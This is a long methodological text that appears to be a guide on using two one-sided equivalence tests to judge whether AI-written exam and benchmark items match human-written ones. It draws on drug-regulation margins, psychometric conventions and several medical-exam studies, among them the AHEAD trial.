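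Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) describes Frederic Lord's equity requirement as the principle that a test-taker should have no reason to care which form they take. Taken strictly, this requirement is too demanding even for human writers. Lord had already observed in *Rigorously and Nonrigorously Parallel Test Forms* (1964) that forms used interchangeably are never rigorously parallel in practice. Holding a language model to a standard that two groups of experts could not meet would be unreasonable, so a study ideally also measures the human-to-human baseline, meaning how much two human-written pools differ.

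Test forms differ somewhat in difficulty even when developers make them as similar as they can, according to a training module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025). Testing organizations adjust scores to compensate for these differences, a process called equating. Lord's theorem held that equating could satisfy equity only for forms that were parallel or perfectly reliable, but *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (2019) found a fault in his proof and argued that a relaxed version of the problem allows equating regardless of the forms' reliability or length.

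Whether a programme equates its forms affects which properties need an equivalence test. A programme that equates can tolerate AI-written items that are somewhat easier, provided it collects good enough data for the adjustment. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that an error in the conversion can affect every test-taker's score. Equating also does not correct a wrong answer key or make a factual-recall question measure clinical judgement. Most benchmark developers do not equate, so a shift in difficulty directly affects their published scores.

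Two of the exam studies compared each doctor's scores on the two sets. In Singapore, the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the individual differences, ran from 8.2 marks lower on the AI-assisted set to 4.3 marks higher. The researchers correctly concluded that the sets were not interchangeable for individuals, but most of the disagreement probably arises because the tests were short. The researchers estimated reliability, the share of score variance that reflects true scores, at 0.38 for the AI-assisted set and 0.60 for the educators' set. With those values and the published standard deviations, random error alone would put the limits about 6.1 marks either side of the average difference, and the actual limits are 6.3 marks either side. Two sets of 30 questions by the same educators should disagree almost as much, with limits about 6.0 marks either side. The AI-assisted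 set differs in that doctors scored about two marks lower on it on average and its scores were less reliable.

The correlation between the two scores was similar in Singapore (0.49) and Hong Kong (0.45), but the results differ after correcting for the tests' reliability. Unreliable tests cannot correlate strongly, so a standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Singapore this gives 0.49 / √(0.38 × 0.60) = 1.03. True scores cannot correlate above 1, so the excess is estimation error, and the data are consistent with both sets measuring the same thing. In Hong Kong, where the reliabilities were 0.75 and 0.83, the corrected value is only 0.57. The AI-written and human-written questions may therefore have measured partly different abilities there, as the gap in higher-order questions would suggest. This is weak evidence, though,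 because it comes from 24 doctors who took a mock exam and a real one three weeks apart.

Law and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement) of 0.62, which they call moderate. That figure must apply to the average of each doctor's two scores, because for a single score it could not exceed the ordinary correlation of 0.45. Anyone who wants to replace one set of items with the other needs the figure for a single score.

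### Choosing the human items

If a claim of equivalence is a shortcut, it is only as valuable as the evidence for the human-written items. The Ethiopian exam questions described earlier had a mean discrimination of 0.08, so a model could match them with items that barely separate strong students from weak ones. Even a flawless equivalence test would then show only that both pools are similarly poor. Even in Hong Kong, both averages fell below 0.30, the level Law and colleagues consider good for a high-stakes exam. Of the human-written items, 51% reached that level, compared with 38% of the AI-written ones. A developer should therefore set a minimum standard as well as an equivalence margin, and check that the human-written pool meets it.

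The pool should also represent more than one writer. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology examinations* (2025), researchers at a Turkish medical school compared five questions by ChatGPT-4o with five by a single radiologist. Students answered 58% of the radiologist's questions correctly and 46% of ChatGPT's, so the AI-written items were harder, whereas in Hong Kong they were easier. The radiologist was well qualified, with nine years of experience and a doctorate in medical education. But with only one human writer, we can't tell whether the gap reflects a general difference between ChatGPT and human writers or this radiologist's habits, and five questions from each source would be too few in any case. The Hong Kong pool, with 26 writers contributing about four questions each, is a much better basis for a claim about experts.

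The best human-written items to compare against are usually the ones that the AI-written items would replace. If a school would otherwise use questions that its own lecturers write in a hurry, matching those may be all it needs. That result would support a claim about the school's lecturers, but not about experts. A random sample from the existing item bank, or a new set that the usual writers produce under their usual conditions, is better than a set that the investigators pick by hand.

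A report should state how many people wrote the human items, their qualifications and training in item writing, how many items each contributed, and what instructions they received. It should describe the review in the same detail, including how many items the reviewers rejected and whether they knew which items were AI-written. The six reviewers in Hong Kong did know, because blinding them would have disrupted the exam's normal production, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the counts of flaws. This is less of a concern for the doctors' answers.

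Both sources should also work from the same blueprint, a plan that fixes how many items cover each topic and, ideally, each kind of thinking. Otherwise a difference in difficulty may only mean that one pool has more questions on a hard topic. The Singapore researchers had one AI-assisted and one educator-written question for each of 30 topics. The Hong Kong exam draws a quarter of its questions from each of anatomy, pathology, pharmacology and physiology, but this evidently did not stop ChatGPT from writing mostly questions that test remembering and understanding facts. An investigator judging the model as a replacement for the experts should count that tendency against the model. One who wants to know whether the model writes good higher-order questions when told to should fix the number of such questions in the blueprint.

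### Raw, filtered or edited output

The AI-written items need an equally exact description, including whether they are raw, filtered or edited. Raw output is everything the model returns for a given prompt. Filtered output is what remains after a person or program discards the bad items, and edited output includes changes to the wording, options or answer key. Edited items may reflect the editor's work more than the model's. The number of discarded items also matters, because a developer who generates 1,000 questions and keeps the best 50 is testing the filter as much as the model.

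Human-written items are also reviewed, and the two pools should receive the same treatment. Items from an established bank have often been kept after use in earlier exams, so comparing them with unedited AI output puts the model at a disadvantage. Comparing experts' first drafts with edited AI output favors the model. In the Turkish study, two faculty members checked ChatGPT's questions for accuracy and the quality of the wrong options, but a research assistant checked the radiologist's questions only for factual and grammatical errors.

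The reviewed version also takes more human time to produce than the raw one. Law and colleagues report 24.5 person-hours for the AI-written set and 96 for the human-written one. Of the 24.5 hours, only 4.5 went on planning, prompting and generating questions, while the reviewers spent 15. A developer therefore cannot claim both the 4.5 hours of the raw version and the quality of the reviewed one. Review also does not necessarily bring the items up to standard. In Singapore, six of the 30 AI-assisted questions still had negative discrimination after clinicians had edited them, compared with three of the educators' 30.

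In the Singapore setting, an investigator might therefore compare questions that ChatGPT-5.1 drafts from the 30-topic blueprint, and that clinicians edit once, with questions that the exam's usual writers produce from the same blueprint with the same review. The testable claim would be that the AI-drafted questions have the same average difficulty and are no more likely to have a wrong key. To test it, the investigator still has to define "the same" and "no more likely" numerically.

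## Setting the equivalence margin

The investigator needs an equivalence margin to define "the same average difficulty" numerically. If the margin is too wide, pools that differ in ways people care about will pass, and if it is too narrow, even identical pools will usually fail unless the study is very large. For the invented pools described earlier, in which the experts' items have an average difficulty of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the established ways of choosing a margin give values from about one percentage point to more than 15.

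### Limits from drug regulation

The best-known margin is the 80–125% rule for generic drugs. It rests on a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in the amount reaching the bloodstream does not matter to patients. The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because regulators compare ratios, and 1/0.80 = 1.25 gives the same result whichever product is divided by the other. Regulators do not apply the rule uniformly. For drugs where a small change in dose can do harm, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that FDA's 2022 draft guidance advised sponsors to also meet a second limit, scaled to the variability of the original product.

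The rule transfers badly to test items because its limits depend on whether we count right or wrong answers. Applied to the experts' average difficulty of 0.62, which is the proportion of right answers, it allows a range of 0.50 to 0.78. Applied to their proportion of wrong answers, 0.38, it allows 0.30 to 0.48, which means an average difficulty between 0.53 and 0.70. This problem does not arise for the amount of a drug in the blood, which has a natural zero and no ceiling.

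The choice of ratio can decide the result. In the German anaesthesiology exam, which compared only 29 items, the AI-written items would pass on the ratio of the proportions correct, where the 90% interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.13, but fail by a long way on the ratio of the proportions wrong, where it runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.0.

Regulators use a different method when a company wants to show that a new drug works by comparing it with an established one instead of a placebo. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug compared with placebo, estimated from past trials. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it cannot exceed M1.

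FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, shows the calculation. In past trials the older drug streptokinase had lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% lower limit of 2.1. The agency took the lower limit as M1. It then decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. When M1 is the lower limit, weaker evidence about the old drug makes the margin for the new one stricter.

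For an item pool, a "whole effect" requires something comparable to a placebo. Discrimination has one, because items with randomly assigned answer keys would have an average discrimination of about zero. The experts' whole effect is then simply their average discrimination. In the Hong Kong emergency medicine exam this was 0.26, and the published figures imply a 95% lower limit of about 0.21. Keeping half of that gives a non-inferiority margin of about 0.105. The 90% interval for the difference extends down to −0.10, so ChatGPT's items would just pass. With the 95% interval that FDA uses in these trials, the result would be too close to call from rounded figures. (A real study should take the experts' average from earlier exams, so that the margin does not depend on the data it will judge.)

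An advantage of this method is that it sets a small margin when the human items are poor. In the Ethiopian exam with an average discrimination of 0.08, keeping half of that would allow a loss of at most 0.04. But the method doesn't work for difficulty. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a difficulty of about 0.25, and a pool closer to that value is harder, not less effective.

The share to keep is also hard to justify. When FDA published its draft in 2010, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry, objected that the choice was subjective and often poorly understood. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version did not redefine M2. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives an example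 in which the established drug's effect has a 95% interval from 10 to 16, so a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the benefit. The draft accepts such a fraction as a safeguard when a company only has to show that a drug works at all, but not as the sole justification for a claim that two drugs are about equally good, because losing a large part of a large effect may be unacceptable. FDA likewise expects equivalence margins to be smaller than M2 in most cases.

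The two agencies differ on how a drug's other advantages should affect the margin. This matters for AI-written items because their main attraction is their low cost. FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug has shown an important advantage, for instance in safety. The European draft rejects wider margins based on advantages that a company only expects at the planning stage. It recommends testing for the advantage separately and then weighing it against any loss. That seems the better practice for test items too. A school may reasonably accept somewhat worse questions because they cost a tenth as much, but it should not call them equivalent for that reason.

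Several of these texts have changed recently. FDA still listed its 2016 non-inferiority guidance as final in March 2026, and its revised bioequivalence guidance became final in May. Neither is legally binding. The consultation on the European draft closed on 31 May 2026, and EMA still listed the text as a draft in August. EMA's 2005 guideline on non-inferiority margins stays in place until the agency adopts a final version. The draft does not cover bioequivalence. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators align their rules, has planned three guidelines on that subject. FDA issued the first, M13A, in October 2024, and *EMA publishes Draft of ICH M13B Guideline on Bioequivalence* reports that the second went out for consultation in April 2025. ICH's general guidelines on trial statistics (E9) and on choosing a control group (E10) still apply.

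### Fractions of a standard deviation

Researchers who have no margin in natural units often use a fraction of a standard deviation. An's study of SAT questions used 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional value for a small effect. In the invented example, this gives a margin of 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The approach is popular because it works for any measure and requires no knowledge of how people will use the items, but its main weakness is that it ignores that use.

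The margin depends on how much the human-written items vary in difficulty. If their difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin would be 0.02, and if the standard deviation were 0.35, it would be 0.07. A shift of 0.05 would therefore count as a match in the second case but not the first, although in both it would lower the average student's score on a 100-item exam by five marks.

The choice of standard deviation also matters. A margin of 0.04 is four marks on a 100-item exam. If students' total scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, that is 0.4 standard deviations, which few people would call negligible. If the investigator calculates the standard deviation from the study's own data, the margin will change with the results. Using the standard deviation from an earlier exam avoids this.

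*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) recommends considering standardized effects when the original units are hard to interpret. A margin for difficulty does not need standardized effects, because proportions of correct answers are easy to interpret.

### Thresholds from testing organizations

Psychometricians have their own conventions for negligible differences. One is the "difference that matters", defined as half a reporting unit, which Dorans and Feigenbaum (1994) proposed while working on a revision of the SAT. SAT section scores go up in steps of 10, so the threshold is 5 points. On a 50-item test that reports whole marks, the threshold is half a mark, or a difference of 0.01 in average item difficulty.

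The reasoning is that rounding would hide much of any smaller difference. But if unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole marks, a shift of 0.4 marks still changes the rounded score for about 40% of test-takers. The threshold also depends on how the organization reports scores, so a switch to half marks would halve it even if the items stayed the same. Dorans and Feigenbaum were comparing score conversions, after equating had removed most of the difference in difficulty. Many pairs of human-written tests would fail such a strict margin before equating.

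A more lenient convention comes from research on differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. The American testing organization ETS matches test-takers on their scores and then compares the groups' odds of a correct answer. It multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 to put it on a scale called delta. ETS treats DIF as negligible if it is smaller than one delta unit or not significantly different from zero, large if it is at least 1.5 units and significantly greater than one, and intermediate otherwise.

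One delta unit corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, which is a change of nine or ten percentage points from a difficulty of 0.62 but only about two from 0.95. Unlike the 80–125% rule, this scale treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, so it suits pools with very easy or very hard items. But the threshold applies to a single item. On a 50-item test, a ten-point disadvantage on one item lowers a group's average score by a tenth of a mark, while a ten-point drop on every item lowers everyone's average score by five marks.

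ETS's rule also counts an item's DIF as negligible if it is not statistically significant, which is the fallacy discussed earlier. Wells, Cohen and Patton (2009) proposed range-null tests for DIF, whose null hypothesis covers a range of values instead of exactly zero. Casabianca and Lewis (2018) developed equivalence tests for the odds-ratio statistic that ETS uses. Both methods still require the investigator to choose the range.

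### Differences between human sources

An investigator can also base the margin on the human-to-human baseline, which is the difference between item pools written by different people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline to set a margin for annotation, where people or models label texts or films.

In one study, researchers measured how well a group of people agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured the agreement again. They set the equivalence margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people.

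| Task | Agreement among people | With the model | With random labels | Average margin | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 | Pass (p = 0.004) |
| Judging whether statements are true | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 | Fail (p = 0.155) |

The margin was wider for the task on which people agreed less. Random labels lowered agreement on that task by only 0.008, about a quarter of the margin. They failed the equivalence test (p = 0.092), but probably only because the margin was so unstable. Its standard deviation across ten runs of the analysis was 0.030, nearly as large as its average. This instability may also explain why the model failed despite matching the human agreement almost exactly. With a stable margin of 0.034, random labels would pass as a substitute for a person in a sufficiently precise study.

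Part of the problem is that one annotator out of 43 has little influence on the group's agreement. The other part, which would also affect item pools, is that the observed gap between two human sources includes sampling error as well as any real difference. Suppose two groups of experts write items with the same true average difficulty and a standard deviation of 0.20. With 10 items from each group, chance alone will produce an average gap of 0.07 between their mean difficulties. The average gap falls to 0.03 with 50 items each and 0.016 with 200. An investigator who uses the observed gap as the margin therefore tends to get a wider margin, which is easier to meet, by collecting fewer human items. Careless writers whose items vary more will also tend to widen it.

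Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, tie the margin to human disagreement differently. In a panel of three annotators, replacing one person with a model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. The margin is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01 when human agreement is 0.9, and 0.08 when it is 0.2. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, where one replacement matters less.

Noisier human labels still produce a wider margin, but Omar and colleagues simulated the effect. A model that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 and began to pass below that level. They therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. They also chose the 10% figure by simulation. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of simulated models that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. This is better support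 than most margins have. To use this approach for item pools, a researcher would first have to define what makes one pool truly better than another.

Drug regulators face a similar problem with products whose absorption varies a lot within the same patient. The FDA lets the bioequivalence limits widen with the variability of the original product, but the estimated ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%. This method is now part of the 2026 statistical guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*.

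A baseline for item pools needs a similar cap. The investigator should collect items from several human writers or groups, subtract sampling error to estimate how much the sources differ, and use a cautious, low estimate. Even then, the baseline reflects only what human writers achieve, which may not be good enough for the purpose. It is most useful for detecting a margin so strict that a second group of experts would fail to meet it.

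### Margins based on decisions

For the invented pools, these methods give the following margins for average difficulty.

| Basis of the margin | Range that counts as a match |
|---|---|
| 80–125% of the proportion correct | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| 80–125% of the proportion wrong | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| One delta unit | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| 0.2 standard deviations of item difficulty | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Half the typical chance gap between two human pools of 50 items | −0.016 to 0.016 |
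| Half a mark on a 50-item test | −0.01 to 0.01 |

Which of these is right depends on what people will do with the scores, so statistics cannot determine it. The better approach is to start from a decision and work out how large a difference would change it.

Suppose model A scores 71% and model B scores 68% on a human-written benchmark, and a company wants to buy the better one. The benchmark's developer replaces the items with AI-written ones after showing that each model's scores on the two sets of items are equivalent within five percentage points. A's true score on the new items could still be just above 66% and B's just below 73%, which would put B ahead by almost seven points. A five-point margin is therefore too wide for this choice.

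If the scores of A and B shift by δ_A and δ_B, the new gap between them is 3 + δ_A − δ_B. When each shift can be anything up to Δ in either direction, we can be sure the order won't reverse only if Δ is at most 1.5. That may be stricter than necessary, because easier items usually help both models. If both scores rose by four points, the company's choice would be unaffected, but the items would fail a margin of 1.5. It is better to put the margin on the difference between the shifts, because the order reverses only when A loses more than three points relative to B. If the company wants to preserve at least half the gap, as FDA did with streptokinase, the margin on that difference is 1.5 points.

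For an exam, the relevant decision is usually who passes. Suppose scores on a 100-item exam are normally distributed with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 52. About 16% of candidates fail. If new items may be up to 0.05 easier or harder on average, the failure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 31%. An exam board that wants to keep the failure rate within two percentage points of the current rate needs a margin of about 0.008. Showing equivalence within that margin would take thousands of items from each source, so the board would do better to equate the scores.

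A well-justified margin can thus still be impractical. In that situation, the European draft guideline advises researchers to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate equivalence to the expected standard, rather than choose an "arbitrary achievable margin." The same advice applies to a developer with 50 items.

### Choosing the margin before or after the data

Preregistration, which means publicly recording the analysis plan before collecting data, prevents the investigator from fitting the margin to the result. The plan should give the margin as a number in natural units and explain which decision or evidence it comes from. The Cologne study's preregistered plan gave no such number.

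Campbell and Gustafson show the problem with choosing the margin after seeing the data. If a 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, a researcher can set the margin at 0.51 and claim equivalence. Someone who always chooses the margin this way will always find equivalence, whatever the true difference is. In their simulations, the rate of false equivalence claims rises as the margin becomes more closely correlated with the data.

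They conclude that a margin can be written down at any time, provided it is independent of the data. In a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, the company planned to show superiority and set no non-inferiority margin. When the trial failed to show superiority, FDA's reviewers applied the standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.3, so they accepted non-inferiority. The standard existed before the trial, so nobody could have fitted it to the results. Testing programmes have few such standards for item pools, so a margin chosen afterwards is much harder to defend.

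A margin fixed in advance can still be too generous. Two trials compared ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, with warfarin, using a preregistered margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. Both trials passed, but an FDA advisory committee judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

Narrowing a margin after seeing the data is less suspicious than widening it. European regulators gave the example of a bioequivalence trial with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15, which would still be satisfactory if the required limits later became 15% either way. Widening the limits to fit an interval from 0.75 to 1.20 would not be acceptable. Campbell and Gustafson point out that allowing margins to be narrowed afterwards encourages researchers to preregister the widest margin they can and shrink it later.

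Their remedy is to have someone without a stake in the result choose the margin. Under their proposed publication policy, journal editors and reviewers would assess it before the study starts. For AI-written items, the exam board or the benchmark's users are the natural choice, because a company that sells generated questions benefits from a wide margin.

### Reporting the smallest passing margin

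Researchers can report the smallest margin at which the test would pass instead of choosing one. For two one-sided tests at the 5% level, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Five of the exam studies discussed earlier report enough to calculate this margin for difficulty.

| Study | Items (AI / human) | 90% interval | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|
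| Linde and colleagues | 24 / 24 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 50 / 50 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | 15 / 14 | −0.14 to 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Law and colleagues | 100 / 100 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Knight and colleagues | 25 / 25 | −0.03 to 0.17 | 0.17 |

None of these studies could support a claim of equivalence within ten percentage points. Saying so is more useful than saying "comparable" or "no significant difference", and it does not require readers to accept anybody's margin. But two studies can have the same smallest passing margin for different reasons, as those by Hölzing and by Law do. Hölzing's observed difference was tiny but very imprecise, so a larger study might support a much smaller margin. In Law's study, the AI-written items really were easier, and more data would not remove the gap. Researchers should therefore report the whole interval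 as well as the smallest passing margin.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this approach to study whether language models can detect changes to their internal computation. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered run than to a randomly chosen unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was about 0.5007 across 11,216 paired trials. Ferrara reported the tightest margin the data supported, which was 0.15 percentage points either side of chance.

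That bound is impressively small, but it applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers, and a small margin for one measure does not rule out a large difference in another. One model gave the same answer in every usable trial, so the AUROC of its answers was exactly 0.5, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that researchers should generally report such a margin instead of a test result. At the 5% level, a correctly calculated margin will exceed the true difference at least 95% of the time. Anyone making a decision can then work out their loss if the difference were that large, and be 95% confident that the actual loss will be no greater. A pass or fail at a fixed margin is enough only when the loss depends only on whether the true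 difference exceeds that margin. Koobs and Koning think this is rare, because otherwise researchers would not find margins so hard to choose.

Their guarantee requires the researcher to fix the confidence level in advance. It no longer holds if the researcher calculates margins at several levels and reports the most attractive one. They offer researchers who want to choose the level afterwards a method based on e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid under this kind of selection.

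The main objection is that the smallest passing margin is not a test, because no result can fail it. Campbell and Gustafson make this point, citing the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's argument about replication. A second study of the same size that uses the first study's smallest passing margin will pass only about half the time, since its observed difference is as likely to be larger than the first study's as smaller. Koobs and Koning reply that the number is a bound on the true difference and does not have to work as a test. They are right, but a developer who reports a margin of 0.12 and then calls the pools equivalent is using the bound as a test, and no result could have failed it.

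Committing to a margin before seeing the data makes a claim of equivalence persuasive. Reporting only the smallest margin at which the test passes gives up that commitment, but it suits a benchmark whose many users have different needs, because each can compare that margin with the largest difference they could tolerate. An exam board deciding whether to replace its questions has one use in mind, so it can set the margin in advance.

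## Running the two one-sided tests: a worked example

After fixing a margin, the investigator needs only the observed difference between the two pools and its standard error to run TOST. The arithmetic is no harder than that of an ordinary t-test.

### The calculation

Let δ be the true difference in average difficulty (AI minus human), d the observed difference, SE its standard error and Δ the margin. TOST has two null hypotheses. The first is δ ≤ −Δ, meaning that the AI-written items are harder by at least the margin. The second is δ ≥ Δ, meaning that they are easier by at least the margin. Each has its own t statistic:

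t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE

t₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

A large positive t₁ is evidence against the first hypothesis, and a large negative t₂ is evidence against the second. An ordinary t-test uses d / SE, which measures how far d is from zero instead of from the margins.

In the invented example with 50 items in each pool, d and SE were both 0.04. With a margin of 0.05, t₁ is 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25 and t₂ is −0.01 / 0.04 = −0.25, which give one-sided p-values of 0.013 and 0.40. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI-written items are not harder by 0.05 or more, but almost no evidence that they are not easier by 0.05 or more. Equivalence requires both, so the TOST p-value is the larger of the two, 0.40, and the study does not show that the pools are equivalent.

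Now suppose each pool has 200 items and the observed difference is 0.01. The standard error is 0.02, so t₁ is 3.0 (p = 0.001) and t₂ is −2.0 (p = 0.023). The larger p-value, 0.023, is below 0.05, so the pools pass at the 5% level.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ gives the same result as the two tests. Let t* be the value that cuts off 5% in one tail of the t-distribution, about 1.65 in a large study. The test rejects the second hypothesis when (d − Δ) / SE is below −t*, or equivalently when d + t* × SE is below Δ. It rejects the first hypothesis when d − t* × SE is above −Δ. The values d − t* × SE and d + t* × SE are the ends of the 90% interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. In the 200-item example, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, inside the margins.

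The formula also shows when a study cannot pass. With 50 items in each pool, t* × SE is about 0.066, which is more than the margin of 0.05, so the pools would have failed even if their observed averages had been identical.

Researchers who run several tests often have to lower the significance level for each one, but TOST needs no such correction. If the pools differ by the margin or more, only one of the two null hypotheses is true, because the difference cannot be both below −Δ and above Δ. TOST wrongly declares the pools equivalent only if it rejects that true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

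Software usually prints both tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Equivalence Testing With TOSTER* demonstrates an R package on a replication study with groups of 95 and 89 people and averages of 5.25 and 5.22. The t statistics are 3.48 (p = 0.0003) and −3.03 (p = 0.0014). The larger p-value, 0.0014, is the equivalence result, while the ordinary p-value is 0.82. The text gives the margin as 0.48 standard deviations, which is 0.43 in the study's original units, but the printed command enters 0.43 as standard deviations. The printed output is for the correct margin. Running the command as printed would test a stricter margin, which could change the conclusion in a closer case.

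The 5% level is a choice. Drug regulators use 90% intervals for generic drugs, but the EMA's draft guideline asks for 95% intervals in other equivalence and non-inferiority comparisons, which halves the chance of a false pass to 2.5%. In *Non-inferiority trials*, Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016) reviewed 168 non-inferiority trials from leading medical journals and found that in 43% of them the stated error rate and the reported interval did not match, or it was unclear whether they did. A report on item pools should therefore state both the level and the margin.

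### Four possible results

The ordinary test and the equivalence test test different hypotheses, so either can be significant whether or not the other is. The examples below all use a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20 within each pool.

| Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Items per pool | Observed difference | 90% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Pass | 200 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | The pools match within the margin |
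| Significant | Pass | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.035 | There is a difference, but it is smaller than the margin |
| Significant | Fail | 200 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | There is a difference, and it may be larger than the margin |
| Not significant | Fail | 50 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | The study is inconclusive |

"Different and equivalent", as in the second row, sounds like a contradiction, but only because "equivalent" suggests "identical".

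The ordinary test gives the same result in the first and last rows. Tomek and colleagues recommend the equivalence test because it distinguishes a match from an inconclusive study. Most of the exam studies discussed earlier would fall in the last row at any margin below ten percentage points.

In the third row, the true difference could still be 0.03, which is inside the margin. We could conclude that the pools differ by more than 0.05 only if the whole interval lay beyond 0.05.

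### Other kinds of data

The formulas above suit two separate groups with roughly normal data. When the groups have different standard deviations, Welch's t-test calculates the standard error without assuming they are equal. Other designs need other versions of the test, but the investigator still compares an interval with the margins.

When the same people answer both sets of items, the data are paired, and the investigator tests the average of each person's difference in score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of people. In the Singapore study, 73 doctors averaged about two marks out of 30 lower on the AI-assisted questions, and the published limits of agreement imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about 3.2 marks. The standard error is therefore 3.2 / √73 = 0.37, and the 90% interval runs from about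 −2.6 to −1.3 marks. The two sets would pass the equivalence test with a margin of three marks but fail with a margin of two. Treating the scores as coming from two separate groups of doctors would have made the standard error roughly 40% larger.

The textbook standard error for a difference in proportions, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), is unreliable when wrong keys are rare. Suppose reviewers find none among 50 AI-written items and none among 50 human-written ones. The standard error is then zero, so the pools pass the equivalence test at any margin. Yet a source that gets 5% of its keys wrong will produce 50 correct ones about 8% of the time. Score-based intervals work better for small counts, and here they give a 90% interval of about −5 to 5 percentage points.

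Difficulty values are often skewed, with many near 1, as in the German anaesthesiology exam. One option is to shift one pool's values by the margin, run a one-sided rank test such as the Wilcoxon test, and repeat in the other direction. This tests for a shift in the whole distribution, so the result is hard to interpret when the two distributions have different shapes. Another option is to transform the values first, as drug regulators do by taking logarithms, but then the margin must be on the transformed scale too.

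In the bootstrap, the investigator draws items at random from each pool, with replacement, until each new sample is as large as the original pool, and then calculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of these differences give an approximate 90% interval. The method works for almost any statistic, including medians and ratios of standard deviations, but it is unreliable with very few items.

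Bootstrapping the difference itself is important because overlap between two separate intervals doesn't show that the averages are comparable. The *Supplementary Information* to the AHEAD trial, a comparison of AI-written and human-written exams, instead gives a separate 95% bootstrap interval for each exam's distractor efficiency, a measure of how well the wrong options work. The intervals are 27–37% for the AI-written items and 32–43% for the human-written ones, and the supplement interprets their overlap as a sign that the distractors are comparable. From the published averages and standard deviations, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −13 percentage points to zero, so the AI-written average could be a third lower than the human-written one.

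### The AHEAD trial

*Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports the AHEAD trial itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to one of two mock final exams, one with 112 AI-written questions (127 students) and the other with 112 human-written questions (131 students). The students did not know whether AI or humans had written their exam. Random assignment avoids the timing problem in the Hong Kong study.

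Both exams covered the same learning objectives, and every question was a clinical case with five answer options. A separate team of six second-year medical students, who had passed the course a year earlier, prepared each exam. One team prompted ChatGPT-4, checked its questions and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to verify them. If a question failed these checks, the team changed the prompt and generated a new question, but they never edited ChatGPT's text. The other team wrote questions without AI and reviewed each other's work. The trial compares filtered ChatGPT output with student-written questions, so a match would not show that ChatGPT writes as well as the faculty.

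An AI-written question took 4.2 minutes to produce on average, and a human-written one took 19.6 minutes. The researchers concluded that language models can speed up question writing while producing exams that are "psychometrically comparable". The AHEAD registry entry lists the average exam score as the primary outcome but gives no equivalence margin, and the researchers used ordinary difference tests in their analysis.

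The researchers analysed the scores twice, once with all students and once without ten they considered insufficiently engaged. The table shows differences as AI minus human, in percentage points, so a negative value means lower scores on the AI-written exam. The intervals and equivalence results come from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | All randomized students | Engaged students only |
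|---|---|---|
| AI-written exam | 71.0 (SD 9.0, n = 127) | 71.7 (SD 7.1, n = 123) |
| Human-written exam | 73.4 (SD 12.3, n = 131) | 74.6 (SD 9.1, n = 125) |
| Difference | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Standard error | 1.34 | 1.04 |
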